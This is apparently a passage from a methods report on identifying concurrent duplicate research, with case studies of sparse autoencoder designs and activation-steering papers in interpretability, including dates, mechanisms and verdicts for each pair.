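A note in which authors acknowledge concurrent work is also a self-report, and it is easy to collect. An investigator can search full texts for words such as "concurrent", "contemporaneous" and "independently", then read the surrounding sentences. The Leiden team added such a note, explaining that the Irvine paper had appeared while its own was under review and that the protein arrangement in the two was "essentially identical".

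Relying on these notes alone would miss most cases. Only 33% of the losing papers in Hill and Stein's races cited the winner, and a citation doesn't always come with an explanation. Fewer than 14% cited the winner when they came out less than a month after it, compared with 64% when the gap was more than eight months. The closest races give the clearest evidence that the teams worked independently, but they also leave the second team the least time to add a citation.

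A team may also deliberately not mention an earlier result it knows of, to avoid weakening its own claim to novelty. It may call a paper "concurrent" even though it read the paper midway through the project, because the word protects its priority and may excuse it from running a comparison under conference rules. Authors may also make the opposite error, listing a loosely related paper as concurrent work to avoid offending a colleague or a likely reviewer.

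The investigator should treat an acknowledgement of concurrent work as a lead to check. It helps to record its exact wording, the first version of the paper that contains it, and whether the authors claim the same method or only a related one. The version matters because a team can add the note months after its first preprint. The other team's paper may also describe the overlap differently.

Interviews can fill in some of what papers omit. Bikard's did, although he spoke only to authors whose papers other scientists had already cited together with a rival's paper.

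### A short questionnaire

The questionnaire below asks about each respondent's last three completed or abandoned projects, including failures. Asking about a fixed number of recent projects gives the investigator a countable total, unlike asking "have you ever been scooped?" The questionnaire needs to define "near-identical" at the top as having the same problem and essentially the same central method, ignoring differences in models, datasets and settings.

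1. What problem did the project address, and what was its central method? Please also give the month it started, the number of people on the team, and a link if anything became public.
2. Did another team carry out a near-identical project? (Yes, and it is public; yes, but it is not public; partly; no; don't know.) Please name or link to it if you can.
3. When did you first learn of the other project? (Before starting; during the work; after finishing but before publishing; after publishing.) Please give the month, and say whether you heard through a paper, a forum post, a talk, a private conversation or a reviewer.
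4. How many person-months had your team spent by then, and how many did it spend afterwards?
5. What did you do next? (Published as planned; published sooner; expanded or changed the project; joined the other team; dropped it; something else.)
6. If the approach failed, did you write it up anywhere that people outside your team could read? Have you since heard of others who tried the same thing?

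Question 3 applies the knowledge test. Question 4 measures how much effort was repeated, but not whether it was wasted. The choices in question 5 include hurrying, expanding the project and abandoning it, the three responses Hill and Stein considered for a team that learns it has lost. The investigator can use the links and descriptions from questions 1 and 2 to compare the answers with pairs found through citations and text.

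### Errors to expect

People forget projects they abandoned early, particularly those that took only a few weeks. A respondent asked for their last three projects may list an older published paper in place of a recent failure. This would make both failures and dropped duplicates look rarer than they are. Asking people to check their calendars, code repositories and shared documents before they answer should help.

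Researchers also misremember dates and how similar projects were. One who lost a race may remember starting earlier than they did, or think the rival's method was closer to their own than it was. To check a sample of answers, the investigator can ask for a dated document or the first commit in the code repository, and have blinded judges compare the two projects. If both teams agree to take part, the investigator can also compare their separate accounts. Estimates of person-months will be rough, so the investigator should report a range with the total.

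Team size introduces another bias. A project with five members has up to five chances to enter the survey, while a solo project has one. The investigator should merge reports of the same project, then give larger teams less weight to offset their greater chance of being included.

Non-response can distort the estimate more than any of these problems. Let $q$ be the response rate and $p$ the share of respondents who report a near-identical project. If nothing is known about non-respondents, the true share could lie anywhere from $qp$ to $qp + (1-q)$. The table applies the response rates of the three surveys described above to an invented result in which 30% of respondents report a duplicate.

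| Survey whose response rate is used | Response rate | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom, 1966 | 89% | 27% to 38% |
| Walsh and colleagues, 1998 | 51% | 15% to 64% |
| Hill and Stein, 2019 | 9% | 3% to 94% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the direction of the bias is hard to predict. People with a painful story about losing a race may be keen to tell it, which would make the result too high. The result would be too low if company researchers can't discuss unpublished projects, or if people who left the field after a failed project never receive the survey.

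The investigator can limit self-selection by drawing names from a list, such as the authors in the collection of papers, instead of posting an open link on a forum. The list should also include participants in mentoring programmes and recipients of small grants, who may have tried a project without publishing anything. A neutral survey title such as "How alignment projects end" is less likely to attract mainly people with a grievance. The investigator could send people who ignore two reminders only question 2, about their latest project. Their answers would show whether they differ from the people who replied at once.

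Even with a good response, the estimate is quite uncertain. If 100 researchers describe 300 separate projects and 15 have a near-identical rival, the rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. One person's projects are likely to be on similar topics, so the real interval is wider. A survey of this size could distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 20%, but it could not show whether the rate had risen from 5% to 7% in a year.

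## Parallel sparse autoencoder designs

Sparse autoencoders are a good first trial of the procedure because nearly every major design since 2023 has a dated preprint or forum post. Researchers already discuss the pairs below, so the pairs show how the tests behave on real papers but can't be used to estimate how often work is duplicated.

### The two papers of 2023

On 15 September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted the preprint *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. On 4 October, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Both teams trained sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations and reported that the latents were easier to interpret than the model's own units. Cunningham's team used small open models from the Pythia family, while Anthropic's used a one-layer model.

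Nobody could have planned, run and written up the Anthropic project in 19 days, so it was under way before the preprint appeared. Lee Sharkey, one of the preprint's authors, had posted an interim report on SAEs with two other colleagues in December 2022, working mainly with synthetic data. If an investigator treats that report as the first appearance of the same project, the gap grows to almost ten months, and the timing test can no longer exclude it as Anthropic's source. The September preprint seems the better starting point, since the interim report had not yet established the result that the two 2023 papers share.

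The teams also built on the same earlier work. Anthropic researchers had argued in 2022 that networks represent more features than they have units, and SAEs are meant to separate those features. Peter and Søgaard credit Yun and colleagues with first proposing dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, as a way to interpret language models. The 2023 papers pass all three tests for concurrent duplication, but the teams were developing a shared idea more than inventing it independently.

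### Five cures for shrinkage

The first SAEs kept most latents at zero with a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values. The penalty also makes the active latents too small. Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1 and whose correct value is $s$. Training minimises

$$(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

which is smallest at $z = s - \lambda/2$. If $s$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, the latent settles at 1.75. Researchers call this shrinkage, and between April and July 2024 they proposed at least five activation functions that avoid or reduce it.

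In the table, $w \cdot x$ measures how well the activations $x$ match a latent's encoder direction $w$, $b$ is the latent's bias, and $a = w \cdot x + b$. Some versions first subtract a constant from $x$.

| Design | Value of the latent (zero if the condition fails) | Condition for firing |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the original) | $a$ | $a > 0$ |
| ProLU | $w \cdot x$ | $w \cdot x > 0$ and $a > 0$ |
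| Gated | $e^{r}(w \cdot x) + c$, if positive | $a > 0$ |
| TopK | $a$, if positive | $a$ is among the $K$ largest for this input |
| JumpReLU | $a$ | $a > \theta$ |
| BatchTopK | $a$ | $a$ is among the $B \times K$ largest in a batch of $B$ inputs |

Training sets $r$, $c$ and $\theta$ separately for each latent. If $w \cdot x = 2$ and $b = -0.5$, a ReLU latent has the value 1.5, because the bias that screens out weak inputs also lowers the strong ones. A ProLU latent has the value 2. Unlike TopK, BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between inputs. If $K$ is 2 and two inputs have latent values of (9, 7, 6, 1) and (3, 2, 1, 0), TopK keeps 9 and 7 from the first input and 3 and 2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 9, 7 and 6 from the first and only 3 from the second.

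The designs are similar. ProLU and JumpReLU both keep a latent at zero up to a threshold, above which it jumps to its full value. Gated does the same after rescaling, because both its firing condition and its value depend on $w \cdot x$. BatchTopK also does this once training ends, when, as Bussmann and colleagues explain, a single fixed threshold replaces the ranking within the batch. The designs differ in how they find the threshold. Gated applies the penalty to the firing decision and not to the value. ProLU and JumpReLU use an approximate gradient for the jump, and JumpReLU also penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

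Gated, ProLU and JumpReLU are the same design if a judge describes the mechanism as "separate the decision to fire from the value", but three designs if the judge looks at the training method. Under the broader description, the closest pair is ProLU, which Glen Taggart posted on the Alignment Forum on 23 April 2024, and Gated, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind released as a preprint the next day. Neither could have started from the other's public version, so they are probably concurrent duplicates.

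JumpReLU came out on 19 July, 87 days after ProLU, and the two functions are nearly identical. Dates can't show whether the JumpReLU team needed ProLU, but six of its seven members had also co-written the Gated paper, so JumpReLU looks like the same group's next step.

TopK, which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI posted on 6 June, replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed number of active latents, an idea they took from a 2013 paper on k-sparse autoencoders. It competes with JumpReLU but doesn't duplicate it. BatchTopK is a follow-up, since *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* describes it as a variant of TopK.

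BatchTopK also shows why the choice of date matters. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda described it in a forum post in July 2024, the same month as the JumpReLU preprint, but didn't release a preprint until December. Comparing preprint dates would put BatchTopK almost five months after JumpReLU. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists only the NeurIPS workshop version of BatchTopK.

Neel Nanda is an author of both, so the pair fails the requirement that the teams be different. He is also an author of at least nine of the 32 works in the joint Matryoshka paper's reference list. In a field this small, removing pairs with a shared author will discard some projects that different people carried out under one mentor. An investigator could instead keep those pairs and ask the mentor, who will usually know whether the two groups had heard of each other.

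### Feature absorption and the nested loss

Larger SAEs can represent finer concepts, but they also make the latents for broad concepts less complete. Nabeshima's latent for female words came from an SAE with 300 latents. The corresponding latent in a 1,000-latent SAE often failed to activate on "Lily" and "Sue" because those names had their own latents. David Chanin and colleagues had named this problem feature absorption in September 2024. It makes a latent's description unreliable, since "female words" becomes "female words except Lily and Sue", and the latent's own activity doesn't show where the exceptions come from.

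Absorption happens because it saves an active latent. Let $g$ and $s$ be orthogonal unit vectors for "female" and "Lily", so that the word "Lily" produces $g + s$. An SAE can represent this sum with two latents, one for each direction. It can also leave the female latent inactive on this word and give the Lily latent the direction $g + s$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second needs only one active latent.

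A Matryoshka SAE removes this advantage by making the first part of the list of latents work alone. If $M$ is a set of sizes, such as the first sixteenth, eighth, quarter and half of the latents and then all of them, the loss is

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only, and $L_{aux}$ is a standard extra term that helps to revive latents that have stopped firing. In the Lily example, put the female latent first and let $M = \{1, 2\}$. If that latent stays silent, the reconstruction from it alone is zero and the error is $\lVert g + s \rVert^2 = 2$. If it fires, the error is $\lVert s \rVert^2 = 1$. The full pair reconstructs the word perfectly either way, so training now favours a female latent that fires on "Lily".

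### The two Matryoshka projects

The two teams built this loss with different settings and tested it in different places.

| | Nabeshima | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on | An artificial model with known features, then a four-layer model of children's stories (TinyStories) | Google's Gemma-2-2B, at layer 8 |
| Training text | 100 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Nested sizes | Ten per batch, nine of them random and one the full SAE | Five fixed sizes from 2,304 to 36,864 |
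| Sparsity | A penalty on the logarithm of the activations | BatchTopK, with an average of 32 active latents |
| Order of latents | Sorted again at every batch, with the most useful first | Left to training |
| Main evidence | Match with the latents of small SAEs | Absorption rate and a set of benchmarks |

In Nabeshima's artificial model, the features form a tree, and a child feature appears only when its parent does. A standard SAE's parent latents did not fire when a child was present, while the Matryoshka latents matched the true features on most runs. In the TinyStories model, one latent in the 25,000-latent Matryoshka SAE correlated at 0.98 with the small SAE's female-words latent. The closest latent in a standard SAE of the same size fired only on forms of "she". The Matryoshka SAEs had worse reconstruction, often about as good as that of a standard SAE 0.4 times the size.

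Bussmann, Leask and Nanda measured absorption with a test from Chanin's group. The test trains a classifier on the model's activations to recognise a property, such as a token beginning with E, then finds the latents that track that property and measures how often a more specific latent activates in their place. The rate stayed around 0.03 for the Matryoshka SAE as its size grew, but reached about 0.29 for the larger standard BatchTopK SAEs. Some of their other results were weaker. Tests that used a few latents to classify text gave mixed results that they couldn't explain, and scores for how easily a language model could describe the latents were between 0.84 and 0.88 for every SAE.

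Other evidence besides the second team's own statement suggests that the projects were independent. Before the team published, one of its members commented under Nabeshima's post that the method already reduced absorption on Gemma-2-2B, so the team had run experiments by then. The two posts also thank no one in common, so there is no sign of a shared source of advice, though this isn't proof because acknowledgements can leave out casual conversations.

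Their published sources do overlap. Both posts take the nesting idea from Matryoshka representation learning, which Aditya Kusupati and colleagues introduced in 2022 to train embeddings that still work when cut short. Both use the absorption problem that Chanin's group had described three months earlier, and both discuss the second team's previous work on SAEs trained on the decoders of other SAEs. Nabeshima also cites a 2014 paper on nested dropout, a method for ordering a network's units by importance. With a precise problem, a test for it and a suitable technique all in print, it isn't surprising that two groups combined them. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda thank Tom White for "first planting the seed" of applying Matryoshka representations to SAEs, so at least one other person had seen the connection before the second project was finished.

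In the same comment, the member of the second team asked whether Nabeshima wanted to collaborate, or at least to "coordinate on not doing duplicate work". Nabeshima replied that several independent validations of an approach also seemed valuable, and suggested a call. They then wrote the joint paper with Adam Karvonen, who had helped the second team run its benchmarks. Bussmann and Nabeshima shared first authorship and decided the order of their names by coin toss.

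### What the second project added

Nabeshima's post left open whether the method worked on a larger model, which it listed as a limitation, and whether the method could be combined with TopK activations. The second post answered both questions within about a week. It also replaced hand-picked examples and correlations with a measured absorption rate, which other researchers can compare with their own.

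The second project alone would have left different gaps. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had trained only one Matryoshka SAE, and their five sizes were nested parts of it, so one lucky training run could have affected every result. They also had no test case with known true features. Nabeshima's artificial model supplied one, and its parent latents show directly that the loss works as designed. The teams used different models, code and measures, so their agreement that nesting reduces absorption is an independent replication.

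The differences between the two designs were useful as experiments. Bussmann and colleagues compared random with fixed group sizes on Gemma-2-2B and found similar results, with random sizes slightly worse on two measures. They also tried to stop the larger groups from influencing how the smaller ones learn, which reduced absorption when few latents were active but made several other measures worse. Nabeshima had tried something similar and found that the later latents became much less interpretable. Nabeshima had also recommended sorting but withdrew the recommendation after rechecking the evidence, and Bussmann and colleagues' design had worked without sorting.

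Agreement between the teams could not reveal a flaw in an assumption they shared. Both designs rely on a small SAE learning the broad concept cleanly. A commenter under Nabeshima's post tested this with one parent feature and two children that never occur together, each present 40% of the time when the parent is. With the parent's direction $g$ and the children's directions $s_1$ and $s_2$, the average input is then

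$$g + 0.4\,s_1 + 0.4\,s_2$$

so a lone latent reconstructs the inputs better if it leans towards both children. That is what the commenter's single-latent SAE learned, and the first group of a Matryoshka SAE is in the same position. The commenter expected the second team's SAEs to have this problem too. Nabeshima found that the mixing persisted even when training used every possible size. The joint paper reports the same overlap in its artificial model and describes it as small. It isn't known how much it matters in a real language model, where nobody has a list of the true features.

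### Two later papers with the same name

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) introduced another design called the Matryoshka SAE in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* on 27 February 2025, about ten weeks after the December posts. They applied it to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one shared space. They too credit Matryoshka representation learning, and they cite both December posts.

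The nesting works differently. Their SAE lets every latent compete on each input, keeps the $k$ strongest, and repeats this for a series of values of $k$, each double the last. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at all these levels:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{k_i}$ is the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest latents, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. Suppose four latents have the values 1, 0, 5 and 3 on some input. In a December-style SAE whose smallest group is the first two latents, that group has to reconstruct the input using only the latent with value 1. The CLIP design at $k = 1$ uses the latent with value 5, regardless of its position in the list.

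The nested loss from December discourages absorption, but this one would encourage it, at least in an example as simple as Lily. At $k = 1$, a Lily latent that has absorbed the female direction reconstructs the word perfectly, whereas separate latents leave an error of 1 because only one of them counts. Zaigrajew and colleagues had a different goal, which was to avoid shrinkage without forcing every input to use the same number of latents. On CLIP, they found a better balance between sparsity and accurate reconstruction than ReLU or TopK SAEs achieved.

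Blinded judges following the protocol would probably answer "partly" to the questions about the problem and the mechanism. The paper is therefore not a third case of the December duplicate, although its name and vocabulary would put it near the top of a text search. The timing test would not have shown whether the work was independent either. Training each SAE took one graphics processor and at most 30 passes through the data, so ten weeks might have been enough time to do the work starting from the posts.

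A comment under the second December post proposes an intermediate design that would keep the fixed order of latents but apply the nested losses only to those that fire on a given input. Small variations on a new method seem to occur to many readers at once, so counting duplicates requires a narrow description of the mechanism.

Peter and Søgaard are closer to the original. In their May 2025 paper, they say they introduce Matryoshka SAEs, which the two December teams "explored independently and concurrently". The mechanism is the same, with fixed nested sizes of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents and a TopK activation. Their aim was different, since they wanted one SAE that could be shortened to save computing time. They compared the nested design with an alternative that needs less compute, which was to rank the latents of a trained standard SAE by average squared activation and keep only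 the highest-ranked ones.

The gap is more than four months, long enough for a follow-up, so their claim of concurrency needs evidence such as dated code or an early draft. If the claim is true, there were at least three independent Matryoshka projects. A study with a 30-day window would have missed this project either way.

### Dates and verdicts

The verdicts below use the broad description of each mechanism. The citation column concerns what the papers' first versions could contain or do contain.

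| Pair | First public dates | Gap | Citation or shared authors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues; Bricken and colleagues | 15 September and 4 October 2023 | 19 days | Only the later paper could cite the other | Concurrent duplicate, with a shared earlier idea |
| ProLU; Gated | 23 and 24 April 2024 | 1 day | Too close to expect any | Probable concurrent duplicate |
| Gated; JumpReLU | 24 April and 19 July 2024 | 86 days | Six shared authors | Same group's follow-up |
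| ProLU; JumpReLU | 23 April and 19 July 2024 | 87 days | Later paper could cite the earlier | Undecided, but Gated is the likelier source |
| TopK; JumpReLU | 6 June and 19 July 2024 | 43 days | Later paper compares itself with the earlier | Competing approaches |
| TopK; BatchTopK | 6 June and July 2024 | Under two months | Later work names the earlier as its basis | Follow-up |
| JumpReLU; BatchTopK | July 2024 | Under a month | One shared author | Excluded, but worth a question |
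| Nabeshima; Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | December 2024 | About a week | Second cites first | Concurrent duplicate |
| December posts; Zaigrajew and colleagues | December 2024 and 27 February 2025 | About ten weeks | Later paper cites both posts | Related design |
| December posts; Peter and Søgaard | December 2024 and May 2025 | Over four months | Later paper cites both posts and claims concurrency | Unconfirmed |

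### Results on shared benchmarks

Separate teams usually test their designs on different models, so ranking the designs requires a common test. Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, a common test for SAEs, in December 2024. It includes trained SAEs of six designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and one that changes its sparsity penalty during training). The joint Matryoshka paper compares its own SAEs with all six. Bussmann and colleagues trained theirs on the same data, in the same order and with the same settings. The figures below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with about 40 active latents.

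| Measure | Matryoshka | Standard BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed to recognise a token's first letter | 1 | 3 |

The absorption rates are higher than in the December post, which used a different layer, a smaller SAE and fewer active latents. The standard SAE's rate is about ten times the Matryoshka SAE's in both sets of results.

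Matryoshka SAEs also did best on two tests of whether a researcher can remove one concept without disturbing others. In the first, the researcher trains a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all nurses are women, then tries to remove the gender signal by switching off latents. In the second, switching off the latents for one category should make the classifier for that category worse without affecting the classifiers for other categories. As the SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, the Matryoshka design improved or held steady on nearly every measure, while the other designs often got worse.

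The nested SAEs were not better on every measure. Their interpretability scores were about the same as BatchTopK's, and on models trained only to play chess or Othello they did no better than rival designs, and somewhat worse when many latents were active. They also took about 50% longer to train. Peter and Søgaard found that their shortened standard SAEs were more interpretable than the nested ones. Their SAEs were from layer 2 of the same model and had seen a tenth as much text, which may explain the difference, but their finding is still a reason to test the interpretability result again.

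These comparisons are also less independent than the December posts were. Karvonen and Nanda co-wrote both SAEBench and the joint Matryoshka paper, and the design wins by the widest margin on feature absorption, the fault it was built to fix. A comparison by a group with no stake in the benchmark or the design would be a better check.

Benchmark gains may not carry over to practical work. In March 2025, the month of the joint preprint, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks and said it was making SAE research a lower priority. The team still used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, the collection of SAEs it announced in December 2025.

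## Overlapping steering studies

Steering papers are harder to sort than SAE papers. SAE designs differ in a few named parts, and researchers can score them all on reconstruction and sparsity. Most steering papers use the same simple method, but with different models, goals, and names for it.

### The shared recipe

Take $N$ pairs of prompts that differ in one property. Let $p_i^+$ be the prompt that has the property, $p_i^-$ its counterpart, and $a_L(p)$ the activations that a prompt produces at layer $L$. The steering vector, and its addition to the activations $h$ at strength $\alpha$, are then

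$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_L(p_i^+) - a_L(p_i^-)\big), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the property.

Suppose the activations have only two entries. A polite prompt gives (3, 1) and its rude counterpart gives (1, 1). A second pair gives (5, 1) and (1, 3). The differences are (2, 0) and (4, −2), and their average is (3, −1). The first entry is positive in both differences, so it probably tracks politeness. The −2 may only reflect the wording of the second pair, and averaging over hundreds of pairs would shrink such effects.

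### Four papers from 2023

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced ITI, which uses the recipe to make models more truthful. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition (ActAdd), which needs only one pair of prompts. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) grouped methods for detecting and changing concepts inside a model under the name RepE. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced CAA, which averages over many pairs.

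| | ITI | ActAdd | RepE | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public version | Preprint, 6 June 2023 | Forum post, 13 May 2023; preprint, 20 August | Preprint, 2 October 2023 | Preprint, 9 December 2023, after related forum posts |
| Models | LLaMA-7B, Alpaca, Vicuna | GPT-2-XL; later also GPT-J, OPT and LLaMA-3 | Mainly Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 Chat, 7B and 13B |
| Contrast | True and false answers to benchmark questions | One pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" | The same input under two opposite instructions | Multiple-choice questions, each with the two possible answer letters |
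| Place | 48 attention heads | One layer; layer 6 of 48 worked best for a vector about weddings | Several layers in turn | One layer; 13 of 32 in the 7B model, usually 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13B model |
| Goal | Truthful answers | Choice of topic, sentiment, less toxic text | Honesty, fairness and other concepts | Seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal |
| Main result | Score on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose from 32.5% to 65.1% (Alpaca) | Over 90% success in steering text towards weddings, against about 2% without steering | Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 18.1 percentage points | Target answers became more likely for six of seven behaviours (13B) |

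ITI acts on attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between words. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, and steered the heads whose classifiers did best. Their score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that always answers "I have no comment" scores poorly. On LLaMA-7B, steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, compared with 34.8% for the classifier's direction and 31.2% for a random direction.

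RepE departs furthest from the recipe. Its "reading vector" is usually the direction along which the paired differences vary most, rather than their average. Its stronger "contrast vector" involves no averaging. The model runs each new input under two opposite instructions, and the difference between the two runs steers the answer to that input only, so every input requires extra computation.

ITI and ActAdd are the closest pair of the four, and their order depends on which date the investigator uses. ITI's preprint came out 75 days before ActAdd's, but ActAdd's May forum post came out 24 days before ITI's preprint. *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, a forum announcement of the ActAdd preprint, describes the preprint as a write-up of the GPT-2 steering work with a few systematic tests added, so the project should be dated from the May post.

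Li and colleagues probably could not have started ITI in response to that post and finished it in 24 days, since they examined every attention head, tuned two settings and tested the method on four benchmarks. As a rough guide to the work such a project takes, Gavin Leech's project page for *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) records 190 hours of his own time, nearly five full working weeks. He was one of six authors. Turner and colleagues also say that Li's team developed its method independently.

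The ITI paper cites the May post, but the citation may not date from June. The current version links to an edited copy of Llama 2, a model Meta released in July 2023, so that version is a revision. Only the first version can show whether Li's team knew of the post by June.

The two teams used the same central mechanism on problems that only partly overlap. ITI is meant to make a model more truthful, while ActAdd is a general tool for changing the topic and tone of a model's output. Judges following the protocol would probably answer "partly" to the first question, so the pair falls just short of a concurrent duplicate. A judge who described both problems as "controlling a model without retraining it" would count the pair as one.

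Zou and colleagues present RepE as a follow-up, saying that it builds on a series of blog posts that culminated in ActAdd. Some of RepE's many parts may still have begun before May, but only its 21 authors would know which.

CAA is a follow-up too, and it shares an author, Alexander Turner, with ActAdd. Panickssery and colleagues compare CAA with each of the other three methods. They say that ITI extracts its vector the same way and that RepE also tests this averaging method. They describe ActAdd as similar but limited, because it uses a single pair, does not work consistently across behaviours and prompts, and had only been tried on GPT-2-XL.

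The date CAA first became public is uncertain. Zou and colleagues cite forum posts in which CAA's first author used a similar approach to reduce sycophancy. If those posts already contained the central idea, CAA became public before RepE rather than two months after it.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), a fifth paper, came out in the same month as the CAA preprint. Like CAA, it subtracts one average activation from another, but it doesn't use opposite prompts. It subtracts the average on a sample of training text from the average on texts with the desired property. If the sample is typical of the model's input, this removes what all texts have in common. The dates are too close for either preprint to have started from the other. The mechanisms match only partly, so the two papers are close variants, and asking the teams about the overlap would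 be worthwhile.

### Function vectors and task vectors

The clearest duplication in this area is between two papers on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. For example, a model shown that an apple is red and a lime is green answers "yellow" for corn. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd et al., 23 October 2023) reported that a single vector inside the model can represent such a task. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson) reported the same thing a day later.

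Both teams take a vector from a run in which the model sees examples and insert it into a run without any. Hendel and colleagues end the prompt with an arrow, where the model has to produce its answer, and record the activations $\theta$ there after the first $L$ layers. They use a dummy query so that $\theta$ can't depend on the real question. In the second run, which contains only the real question and an arrow, they replace the arrow's activations with $\theta$. Todd and colleagues average the outputs of a small set of attention heads over many prompts for the same task, sum the averages, and add the result to the activations:

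$$\text{task vector: } h' = \theta \qquad\qquad \text{function vector: } h' = h + \sum_{j \in A} \bar{a}_j$$

Here $\bar{a}_j$ is the average output of head $j$, and $A$ is the set of heads that matter most for carrying the task, ten of them in the model GPT-J.

| | Todd and colleagues | Hendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J, Llama 2 and others | GPT-J, LLaMA and Pythia |
| Vector comes from | A few attention heads | The whole state at one layer |
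| Vector is | Added | Substituted |
| Accuracy without examples | From 20% (present to past tense) to 83% (country to capital) on six tasks | About 80 to 90% of the accuracy with examples, averaged over 18 tasks |
| Further test | Adding and subtracting vectors to build new tasks | Inserting one task's vector while the prompt shows examples of another |

The two papers support each other better than any pair of the four steering papers, because their experiments overlap. Both teams used GPT-J and shared at least four tasks: antonyms, plurals, past tenses and capital cities. Both also listed the words that their vectors make most likely, and for the capital-city task, each team found the names of capitals near the top.

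Todd and colleagues report lower percentages than Hendel for most tasks. They mostly tested questions that the model could already answer when it saw examples, so their percentages, like Hendel's, roughly measure how much of that ability the vector preserves. Substituting the whole state may preserve more than adding the output of a few heads, but the teams also used different sets of tasks and models, so the cause of the difference is unclear from these papers.

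Each team's further test added something the other lacked. When Hendel and colleagues showed a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another, it followed the vector 77 to 95% of the time. Todd and colleagues built a vector for "give the capital of the last country in the list" from three others:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last item}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first item}}$$

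In GPT-J, the combined vector was right 60% of the time, compared with 32% for the model with ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for antonyms, where the combined vector scored 7% and the model with examples scored 25%.

The pair passes the three tests. Both teams asked how a model represents a task it has learned from examples, and both answered by moving one vector between runs. They differ in whether they add the vector or substitute it, but the central mechanism is the same. The papers appeared one day apart and share no authors. Hendel's paper went through review for a conference held in 2023, so the project was nearly complete well before October. Todd and colleagues say that Hendel's team independently observed a "cousin" of function vectors in concurrent work.

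Hendel and colleagues do not acknowledge Todd's project in return. In their related-work section, they describe a project by Merullo and colleagues as concurrent. That project also found that a single vector can encode a function. An investigator who searched only Hendel's paper for the word "concurrent" would miss Todd's project but find Merullo's as another candidate to check.

Later papers differ in how closely they link Hendel and Todd. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) calls them concurrent and uses "function vector" for both. It lists a third concurrent study, the "in-context vectors" of Liu and colleagues, whose November 2023 preprint aimed to reduce toxicity and change style, a problem closer to ActAdd's. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) cites Hendel and Todd in neighbouring paragraphs, for separate claims.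 Bikard's method keeps a pair only if later papers always cite the two side by side, so this paper alone would remove a genuine duplicate from his list.

### Character traits and SAE features

More recent candidates are mostly follow-ups. In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a program extracts each direction from a plain description of the trait, and the vector is the difference between two averages. The mechanism is close to CAA's, and both projects made vectors for sycophancy and hallucination, but they came out 19 months apart, outside any reasonable window for concurrent work. Chen's team added the automatic extraction and new uses, such as monitoring a model's character.

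The textbook also describes a later paper that builds vectors for the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. The paper makes ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, and shows that combining them can control several traits at once. A text search would rank it very close to the persona vectors paper, but the later paper uses the pipeline that Chen's team had already published, so it fails the knowledge test.

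Steering with SAE features gives a similar result. *AxBench* (2025) is subtitled "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". *Steering LLMs?* (2026) followed sixteen months later, subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". The papers have nearly the same title and address the same problem, but the second is a reply to the first.

The table gives a verdict for each pair, using first public dates.

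| Pair | Dates | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActAdd; ITI | 13 May and 6 June 2023 | 24 days | Probably independent; same mechanism, partly the same problem |
| ActAdd; RepE | 13 May and 2 October 2023 | 142 days | Follow-up by its own account |
| ActAdd; CAA | 13 May and, at the latest, 9 December 2023 | Up to 210 days | Follow-up with a shared author |
| CAA; mean-centring | December 2023 for both preprints | Under a month | Close variants |
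| Function vectors; task vectors | 23 and 24 October 2023 | 1 day | Concurrent duplicate |
| CAA; persona vectors | December 2023 and July 2025 | 19 months | Outside the window |
| Persona vectors; Big Five vectors | July 2025 and later | Not needed | Follow-up |
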